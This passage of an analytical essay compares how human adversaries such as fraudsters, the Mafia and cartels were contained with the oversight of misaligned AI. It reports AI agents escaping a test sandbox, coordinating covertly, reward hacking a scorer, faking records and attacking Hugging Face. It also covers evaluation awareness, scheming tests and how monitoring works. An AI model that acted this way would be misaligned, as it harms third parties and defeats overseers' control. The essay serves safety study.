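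He does not defend the present system, and agrees that it costs far more than it recovers. Between 2008 and 2019, regulators fined financial institutions $36 billion, or about $3 billion a year, which is as much as Pol thinks authorities recover from criminals. These fines give banks a strong reason to file reports, but much less reason to care whether the reports are useful. Banks count their losses from card fraud, so we can tell that it is contained, but nobody knows the level of laundering well enough to say whether governments are holding it steady.

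### How prosecutors weakened the American Mafia

For much of the twentieth century, American police arrested individual members of the Mafia but did little damage to the organisation. Bosses passed their orders through intermediaries and rarely took part in crimes themselves. Witnesses feared for their lives, and members who went to prison kept quiet.

The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) of 1970 made it a crime to run an organisation through a pattern of offences, which requires at least two within ten years. Prosecutors could therefore present murders, bribery and extortion by different people as the work of one enterprise, and try its leaders together. Each count carried up to 20 years in prison. A 1968 law had already allowed federal investigators to tap telephones and plant microphones with a judge's permission. The government began protecting and relocating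 witnesses in the early 1970s.

Prosecutors rarely used RICO against the Mafia in the law's first decade, but then they used all these powers together. FBI agents hid a microphone in the home of one New York boss, and state investigators hid one in the car another boss rode in. In 1986, a federal jury convicted the heads of three of the city's five Mafia families, along with several senior members, of running a national crime commission. Some were sentenced to 100 years in prison.

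Longer sentences also encouraged members to testify. Salvatore Gravano, the second-in-command of the Gambino family, testified against his boss, John Gotti, whom a jury convicted in 1992. Gravano had admitted to a part in 19 murders, and in return for his testimony he served about five years. Large organisations are especially vulnerable to such defections. If 20 people know enough to convict a boss and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that all of them stay silent that year is 36 per cent (0.95^20).

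New York's Mafia families lost much of their control over trade unions, construction and rubbish collection, but they survived. In October 2025, prosecutors charged members of several families over rigged poker games, some of which involved well-known figures from professional basketball. It is hard to say how much of the decline prosecutors caused, because legal lotteries and casinos competed with the Mafia's gambling business, and many households moved out of the neighbourhoods where it had recruited. Demand for drugs remained, and other groups met it.

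### How Mexican crackdowns moved and splintered the drug trade

Pressure on Mexican drug traffickers was followed by much worse results. President Felipe Calderón of the National Action Party (PAN) sent troops against them in December 2006, and over the next few years drug-related violence killed more than 50,000 people. This does not prove that the crackdown caused the deaths, because a government may send troops where it expects violence to rise anyway.

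*Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) separated the two explanations by studying close elections. Mayors appoint the municipal police chief, and PAN mayors were more likely to help the PAN federal government pursue traffickers. Municipalities that voted heavily for the PAN may differ from others, but which party wins a close election is largely a matter of luck. The main sample had 152 municipalities where the PAN won (70) or lost (82) by no more than 5 percentage points. Before the elections, the two groups were similar in income, population, location and politics.

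Municipalities had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides a year per 100,000 people after a PAN mayor took office than they would have had under another party. The homicide rate rose to about 5.5 times its earlier level where the PAN had narrowly won, and roughly doubled where it had narrowly lost. More than 85 per cent of the drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing one another. Dell's evidence suggests that crackdowns weakened the group that controlled a town, and that rivals then fought to take over the town.

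Dell also tested whether traffickers changed their routes. She modelled the cheapest routes for driving drugs from where they were produced to the American border, assuming that traffickers would avoid municipalities with a newly elected PAN mayor. Each close election therefore changed the predicted routes elsewhere. When a new route was predicted to run through a municipality, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18 per cent, and the monthly chance of a drug-related homicide rose from 4.8 to 6.2 per cent. The seizures are good evidence that traffickers moved, because Dell did not use them to predict the routes.

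Dell's method cannot measure how much of the trade moved and how much stopped. But other evidence suggests that crackdowns do little to reduce supply. She cites research in which a fifteenfold increase in the number of Americans in prison for drug offences raised the price of cocaine by only 5 to 15 per cent. Leadership disputes also split the major trafficking groups, whose number grew from 6 in 2007 to 16 in 2011. The groups left daily decisions to local cells, so that a captured member could reveal little.

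Unlike in New York, murder in Mexico usually went unpunished. Fewer than 20 per cent of homicides led to an arrest, and in several of the most violent states only 3 to 7 per cent did, compared with about 67 per cent in the United States. A rival group could therefore attack a weakened one at little risk. Dell recommends concentrating on violence and enforcing homicide laws rather than on reducing trafficking itself. This would accept that trafficking will continue and try to make it less deadly.

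### What containment depends on

Card companies can contain fraud because each theft is small, so a fraudster must steal many times to make a living, and each theft leaves a record that helps banks recognise the next. Customers also check their statements and complain. Repetition helped Mafia investigators too, who could listen to the same people for months and needed only a few incriminating conversations. Money laundering is harder to contain because a successfully laundered transaction looks normal and leaves no victim to report it.

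Containment also requires punishment that criminals fear and insiders who will defect to avoid it. RICO, the US racketeering law, provided both in New York, but much of Mexico lacked punishment that criminals feared. Many online fraudsters work from countries where British or American police cannot arrest them, so banks rely mainly on blocking payments.

Finally, the victims must be able to absorb the remaining losses. British banks refund almost every customer whose card details are stolen, and they can cover losses of 5.7p per £100 from their ordinary income. Victims of transfer scams can lose their life savings, so the same total may be much harder to absorb when it falls on fewer people.

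Keeping these problems contained takes constant work. British banks stopped £1.33 billion of attempted card fraud in 2025. Had all of it succeeded, card losses would have been more than three times as high, and the easy money would have attracted more criminals. By contrast, once manufacturers have made a steering column safer, it stays safer without further work.

### When a steady rate of failure is acceptable

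If the worst possible loss is limited, a society can treat containment as a question of cost. It makes sense to spend another £1 million on preventing card fraud only if this saves more than £1 million. Eliminating the last few pence of fraud would probably cost more than it saved, and would make cards much more annoying to use. A bad year does not prevent banks from doing better in the next one.

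A limit on the loss is not enough by itself, since nobody would call more than 50,000 deaths acceptable just because the number could have been higher. But it does mean that people can survive their mistakes and correct them. This reasoning fails if a single breach does irreversible damage to the whole society, because then the number that matters is the chance of at least one breach over the entire period. If the yearly chance is *p* and each year is independent, the chance over *n* years is:

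1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A yearly chance of 1 per cent comes to about 39 per cent over fifty years and 63 per cent over a hundred. To keep the fifty-year risk below 1 per cent, the yearly chance would have to be no more than about 1 in 5,000. The risk also adds up across organisations. If ten laboratories each had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an irreversible accident, their combined yearly chance would be about 1 per cent.

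An optimist can reply that the yearly chance need not stay the same. Defences against card fraud have improved, and the British loss per £100 fell by about 4 per cent a year between 2016 and 2025. The next table shows how much difference such a change would make, with every case starting at 1 per cent.

| Yearly chance of a breach | Total risk over 10 years | Total risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
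| Stays at 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Falls by 4 per cent a year | 8 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Falls by 10 per cent a year | 6 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Rises by 5 per cent a year | 12 per cent | 88 per cent |

The reply is strong over long periods. If the yearly chance of a breach stays constant, a breach eventually becomes almost certain. If the chance falls by 4 per cent a year, the total chance never rises above about 22 per cent. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, the total levels off below 10 per cent. Most of the risk then comes in the early years, so improving the defences before the danger begins would help more than improving them at the same pace afterwards.

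But defences against misaligned AI may not improve as quickly as those against card fraud did. Banks learned from millions of successful thefts, whereas people would have to prevent an irreversible AI breach without having seen one, learning only from near misses and smaller failures. The opponent may also improve faster than the defences, which could lead to the outcome in the last row of the table.

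It would take a very long time without a breach to show that the risk is low. If the chance of a breach were 1 per cent a year, there would still be a 61 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without one. Ruling out a constant yearly chance of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 years without a breach. Banks, by contrast, can tell within months whether a new defence against card fraud is working, because thousands of criminals test it every day.

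A misaligned AI that cheats on its tasks or wastes its users' money does limited damage each time, and companies could contain such failures much as banks contain fraud. But Carlsmith's hard case, in which a system has left copies of itself on an unknown number of computers, might be impossible to reverse. A low rate of ordinary failures would therefore be reassuring only if it also made such an escape less likely.

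## How far lessons from human adversaries carry over to AI

The fraudsters, smugglers, bankers and cigarette executives who resisted correction were people or organisations of people. They were few, slow by a computer's standards, and unable to fully trust one another. Most feared punishment, depended on the society they exploited, and were no cleverer than the people pursuing them. If AI systems lack these limits, methods that contained human opponents may work less well against them.

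### Limits that AI may not share

A gang that wants more skilled members has to recruit them or spend years training them. An AI system can be copied, and every copy starts with the skill of the original. Money and available hardware limit how many copies can run. Advanced chips are expensive, and most are in large data centres whose owners can find out who is using them.

An AI system's speed would help it most with mental work. Kane thought that banks adapted faster than regulators when technology was changing quickly, and an AI system might change its approach in minutes, before a regulator could arrange a meeting. Speed would help it much less where it had to wait for a factory, a court or a laboratory.

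Human conspirators also have to trust one another. In the Mafia example, twenty people who might each defect independently had only a 36 per cent chance of all staying silent for a year. Twenty copies of one AI model would tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so their chance of all staying silent could be close to the 95 per cent chance for a single member. But their similarity would also help investigators, because if one copy revealed a plan under a certain line of questioning, the others probably would too.

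Prison deters people because they want to be free. The threat of retraining or shutdown would deter an AI system only if retraining or shutdown interfered with something the system was pursuing. Even then, the threat would give the system a reason to hide its faults as well as to behave.

Criminals depend on a working economy. A Mafia family that bankrupted every builder in New York would have no builders left to extort, and a bank that brings down the financial system usually fails too. AI systems currently depend on people even more, because people make their chips, generate their electricity and repair their machines. This dependence is probably the strongest limit that AI shares with human adversaries. It gives a system with long-term goals a reason to keep society running, though not necessarily to leave people in charge. The limit would weaken if machines took over the supply chain.

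Human adversaries and the people pursuing them were also about equally able. Volkswagen's engineers misled regulators for years, but other engineers understood the cheat once they had measured its effects. No human adversary on record could make plans that its pursuers would never be able to understand. An AI system might one day exceed human ability, and people disagree about how much that would matter.

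### Whether abler agents do more harm

The economist Robin Hanson thinks influence-seeking by AI would matter much less than many people fear. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he answered Christiano's account of influence-seeking by comparing AI systems to hired help. Economists call someone who delegates a task the *principal* and someone who carries it out the *agent*. The agent usually knows things the principal does not, and can use this to do less work or take more pay.

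*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold miner whose employer cannot see how hard he works. The mine yields $2,000 in a good period and $500 in a bad one. The chance of a good period is two-thirds if he works hard and one-third if he does not. His utility from a wage is the square root of its dollar amount, and working hard lowers his utility by 10.

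If the employer could see the miner's effort, she would pay him $100 to work hard (√100 = 10) and keep $1,400 on average. Since she can't, she has to offer a bonus for good periods. Hard work raises his chance of earning it by only a third, so the bonus has to be $900 (⅓ × √900 = 10), leaving her $900 on average. She does better by paying him nothing, letting him shirk and keeping $1,000. Being unable to see his effort costs her $400. Rauba and colleagues give the necessary bonus as $100, but the miner would still prefer to shirk for that amount.

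The miner in this example reasons perfectly, as agents do in most economic models. Hanson points out that economists still tend to find limited losses. He thinks the losses probably grow in proportion to the value of the work, so a principal who delegates more to a more capable agent would lose more but also gain more. Christiano's scenario, as Hanson reads it, requires losses so large that people end up far worse off than if they had never used AI.

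Hanson asks us to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom. He suspects that the child would be better off, on average, with more capable managers. He thinks anyone who believes AI is an exception should have to show why.

One weakness in this argument is that the models fix the agent's options in advance. The miner can work or shirk, but he cannot take the mine. A very intelligent agent may be dangerous because it thinks of an option its principal has overlooked, and these models leave out that possibility.

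Hanson is right that economists have not found more intelligent agents to be more troublesome, but economists have rarely studied agents who are more intelligent than their principals. They usually assume that both sides reason perfectly, or that a capable company is dealing with a less capable customer. Researchers who searched for exceptions in 2020, and asked several specialists in contract theory, found only two papers in which the principal was the weaker reasoner.

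Modest losses can also accumulate. A regent who secretly keeps 2 per cent of what remains in the treasury each year will have half the original sum after about 34 years. The theory covers how much he takes each year, but not what he does with the money, such as hiring an army. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems could likewise gain influence through ordinary losses and only later use it against people.

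Child monarchs were not always safe with capable advisers either. Edward V of England was twelve, the same age as Hanson's imaginary ruler, when his uncle and protector took the throne as Richard III in 1483. Edward disappeared and was probably murdered. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief minister deposed him.

Cases of regents deposing child rulers cannot show that a wide gap in ability makes agents more dangerous, because advisers have deposed many adult rulers too. To show that, we would have to know whether children lost their thrones more often. But the cases do reveal a limit of Hanson's evidence, since economists mostly study agents whom somebody else can punish. An investment manager who robs a client has to worry about the police and the courts, whereas a regent may control both.

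If people could not hold AI agents to their agreements, they might stop using them, but that would work only if people noticed the problem in time and could still manage without the agents. Hanson also asks about the average ruler. A kingdom might do better on average under brilliant ministers even if a few seized power, but a good average is little reassurance if one seizure of power is irreversible.

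Hanson lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are difficult to replace and agents who coordinate easily. Some of these apply to AI, since much of what happens inside a model is hard to interpret and copies of one model may coordinate without negotiating. But a dissatisfied user can often switch to another company's model, and this competition limits how much any one system can take.

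He also thought it was too early to work on the problem because no one yet knew what powerful AI would look like. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2019, because companies sell AI agents that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. In a 2023 experiment using a simple online shopping task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode the objectives of the person they were supposed to serve. Phelps and Ranson described the experiment in a comment on Hanson's post.

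Legal scholars and computer scientists have since applied the theory to such systems. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for permission, or whether it may delegate to other agents.

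Rauba and colleagues find similar problems when one AI system supervises others. The supervisor has not read everything its subordinates have read, and it usually sees their after-the-fact explanation of a decision instead of the reasoning behind it. Rauba and colleagues are more optimistic than Kolt about standard remedies, because whoever designs the group can change its rules and rewards. But a reward influences an agent only if the designer knows what the agent is pursuing, which is uncertain when the system is misaligned.

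### How current AI compares with human experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built simulated company networks to see whether a model can break into them without human help. The first that a model completed was The Last Ones, an attack of 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. By May, a later version had finished it in 6 of 10 and a second network in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

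Those networks were easy targets, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI then built a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

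The newer model needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while the other needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

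Several features of the test made success easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and the network had automatic protection but no security team. The goal was a single administrator's password data. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into, although they still had no login details. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

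In other respects the test may understate the danger. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the model could perform better with improved software around it, a larger budget or a human partner.

Comparing the models with people is harder. The Zero Energy figures show how long the models took but not how long a team of experts would have needed. AISI does estimate human times for its shorter cyber tasks, and in February 2026 it calculated that the length of task models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. But it had timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and had very few timings for the six longest.

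These results most clearly show that AI can make attacks faster and more numerous. An attack that costs $168 and finishes overnight lets someone attempt thousands of break-ins without hiring thousands of experts. The results are weaker evidence that AI has exceeded human ability, since AISI's staff could read the models' work afterwards and explain how the attacks succeeded.

Persuasion allows a more direct comparison between humans and AI. It also matters for correcting AI, because a misaligned system might try to influence the people who audit it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

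In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with either an AI model or a person, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. Other participants chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics, which showed how much ratings changed without persuasion. The table gives the average effect after subtracting that change.

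| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. AI's lead then narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points when the researchers compared each group with the AI conversations in the same experiment, but the improvement in the debaters' own results was too small to rule out chance.

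AI models lost their persuasive advantage over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to messages of about the debaters' length and speed. Without these limits, the models replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced the models' checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive a conversation was. The models seem to have won by saying more, and there is little sign that they had discovered arguments humans couldn't find.

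In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6p on average, and AI increased them by 21.3p. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. The effects on political attitudes also faded. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

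Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The donation experiment is not a good test of this, because people often give to charity willingly and could lose only £1. The conversations were also all by text and between strangers. An auditor whose job is to be suspicious may be harder to persuade than a paid survey participant, though an auditor may also deal with the same system every day for months.

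AI's lead over experts varies by subject and type of skill. AISI reports that models have far surpassed specialists with doctorates or similar experience on its biology questions, where the specialists answered 38 per cent correctly. It adds that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful in a laboratory as an experienced researcher.

### What developers can do that police cannot

So far the comparison has mostly suggested that AI would be a harder opponent than a human. But developers have powers over an AI system that no detective has over a suspect, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor see deception as an engineering problem. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that developers already test powerful models for deception, and that better AI can improve detection as well as deception.

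Access to a system's internals is one of these powers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that its value depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it. Researchers can now read every number inside a model but cannot say what most of them do.

Developers can also rerun a system many thousands of times. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from the internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The new model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A behaviour that occurs in one task in 10,000 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of never appearing in 54,000 tasks. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in simulation as in real use, and OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation.

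If something goes wrong, developers can retrain an AI system, return to an earlier version or switch it off. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. It also reports that AISI had tightened its controls and resumed most testing by October. A police force that discovers a fraud ring cannot stop every member from acting while the force improves its methods.

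These powers cover only the copies a developer controls. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody can then recall every copy. AISI estimates that one such model trailed the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The developer's powers would also not cover a system that had copied itself to other people's computers.

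Developers can also limit what a system can do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving it access only to what it needs for its task, making its actions reversible where possible, and adding automatic cut-offs that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. None of these measures requires knowing whether the system is honest. A bank protects itself from its staff in a similar way, by requiring two people to approve a large payment.

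Defenders can use AI too, and they have the advantage that they can search their own systems before an attacker does. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using leading models to look for security mistakes in the institute's own research platform. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to such work. The same caution applies to attackers, whose models also have to work outside a simulation.

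Carlsmith says that all these methods must scale with the ability of the system they oversee. Having a person approve every action quickly fails to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this approach cancels most of the benefit of automation, so either reviewers end up approving everything or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring and layers of control, including simple, reliable AI systems that watch more capable ones.

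Layers of defence help most when they fail independently. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both. If they miss the same actions, 10 per cent still get through. Two AI monitors trained on similar data may share blind spots with each other and with the system they are monitoring. A weaker but very different monitor could therefore be more useful than another copy of the best model.

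The persuasion study is a small example of oversight with and without such help. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many false claims a persuader made and whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. The researchers could identify the false claims because an automated system picked out each factual claim and searched the web for evidence. People with this tool could check the claims in a conversation that moves too fast to check unaided, as long as the tool is reliable and the persuader doesn't control the evidence.

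## What AI systems have done under testing and correction

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then had to inspect, restrict and shut down its systems. OpenAI and independent investigators have published long accounts of the episode, so we can examine how the agents reacted to limits and how well people corrected them. Earlier experiments on deception give evidence about a less obvious kind of resistance, in which a model behaves better because it recognises a test.

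### Deception before and after training

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against *covert actions* before acting. A covert action is one in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, for example by doing badly on a test on purpose. Across 26 kinds of test outside the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

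The models' awareness of being tested could explain part of the thirtyfold fall in covert actions after training, which otherwise looks like the correction of a passive fault. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them, and they did so more often after the training. The researchers also found that the models took fewer covert actions when they suspected a test.

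Learning to recognise tests is unlikely to explain all of the fall in o3's rate of covert action from 13 to 0.4 per cent. If the training had taught o3 only to recognise tests, and o3 never acted covertly in a test it recognised, it would have had to recognise about 97 per cent of the tests in which it would otherwise have acted covertly. That is a lot, so the training probably improved the model's behaviour as well. Nobody can say exactly how much, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

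Other developers have found the same problem. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor. When its researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. OpenAI's more recent tests of GPT-6 Astra have the same limitation.

We cannot tell from these results whether the models were acting strategically. Training may have favoured cautious behaviour in situations that look like tests, as selection favoured Ofria's digital organisms that "played dead". A model that predicted what its developers would do with the results could produce the same figures. Training a model against a monitor can also teach it to hide what the monitor looks for.

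### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they shared an internal store from which they could install software.

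The store had already caused problems during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note in the store on 12 May asking other agents for a file it lacked. More agents began leaving notes, and by 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. In early July, heavy use by agents broke the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and set up a new message board that worked differently.

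METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the new board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Nearly all were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

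Impossible tasks contributed a lot to this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks have no valid solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find the board and join in.

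Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They then read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the days of further effort, including the attack on another company, could not earn the agents higher scores than the simple cheat would have.

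Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of tricking it. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. Both are forms of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose. But studying the scorer is more adversarial than looking up an answer, because the agent is preparing to defeat a check and not just taking a shortcut.

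### Passive, selection-driven or strategic

Some of the behaviour was easy to change, as we would expect of a passive fault. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, models did so less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its customers. The agents in the incident ran without these. This is encouraging, although models may behave differently outside a test designed after the incident.

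Training seems to have selected for cheating. OpenAI had fixed most of the reward hacks it had found, but training could still reward the ones it had missed. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the model tried to probe its environment more often as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. More worryingly, serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply during training, although the overall rate stayed roughly constant.

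The agents' reaction to the July repair is harder to classify. OpenAI closed the routes they had been using, and they soon found others. The research model had been in training while the first message board existed, so it may already have learned to use the store for communication. But it could not have learned the new method just by repeating the old one. The agents could search for another route within a single run, without waiting for another round of training to select for success.

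The agents' behaviour towards the scorer met every test that separates strategy from selection. They expected a check they had never encountered, acted before it could catch them and tried to interfere with it. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained faked results, all of them small and obvious trials of the technique.

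The agents mostly aimed these efforts at an automated scorer. In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent submitted a malicious change to a program under a misleading description. The agents also made little effort to disguise their plans to deceive the scorer in their *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, even though their developers could read it.

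The incident also shows that models do not always behave better when they know they are being tested. In the experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models that suspected a test were more honest, whereas the ExploitGym agents behaved worse because they knew they were in a test, since much of their reasoning was about how to satisfy the scorer.

### Reward hacking or influence-seeking

Some agents risked or deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after others pressed it.

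This was not pure sacrifice, because many of the volunteers had almost used up their budgets and some thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early. OpenAI also trains its models to work in groups when it gives them a tool for doing so. It believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of this training, so the agents may have been applying a useful habit in the wrong place.

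Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks. They collected passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group, which some of them called a "swarm" or a "collective". This was the closest the incident came to the influence-seeking that worries Christiano and Carlsmith.

But an influence-seeking system also tends to keep its influence, and there is little evidence of that here. Activity on the board fell sharply after 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. The strongest evidence for it comes from 19 July, when agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's store and used it to regain administrator access. The access had outlasted the agents that first gained it, although OpenAI does not report that they left the material for a successor.

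Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Others refused, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. One agent paused because it thought an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Copies of one model can therefore disagree about what to do, but they can also persuade one another quickly.

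The behaviour lies between reward hacking and influence-seeking, but is closer to reward hacking. The agents gained a great deal of access, but mostly for a test score. Nobody has yet shown an AI system pursuing influence over a long period for its own purposes. The outside investigation could not settle whether these agents would have gone further in other circumstances, because that was outside its agreed scope.

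Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also overstepped their limits. Wijk and colleagues note that some of them improvised message boards, as OpenAI's did. At AISI, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). AISI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so this rate is a poor guide to how often they would overstep in ordinary office work.

### How OpenAI corrected the agents

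| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the software store, and takes it offline |
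| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
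| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| About 20 September | OpenAI pauses training again after another agent gains internet access |
| 1 October | Training resumes |

OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers nine days after the attack began. That was much faster than the 18 months regulators spent asking Volkswagen about its emissions, but the agents needed only three days to get from their new message board to Hugging Face's production machines.

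The more serious delay came before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Staff had seen the message board more than six weeks before the attack, and the June alert came two weeks before. The leaders who handled the July breakdown did not know about the board or understand its importance.

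The correction loop therefore failed at a point where the agents were not resisting it. Some people at OpenAI had detected the harm, but the information did not reach the people responsible for finding its cause. The July repair fixed the store but did not change the model's behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined that the operators of a misbehaving robot would shut it down at once and redesign it. OpenAI eventually shut its model down, but only after ignoring or misunderstanding smaller failures.

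OpenAI's later response went much further. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the newest models intended for release, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI also extended automated monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical limit, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

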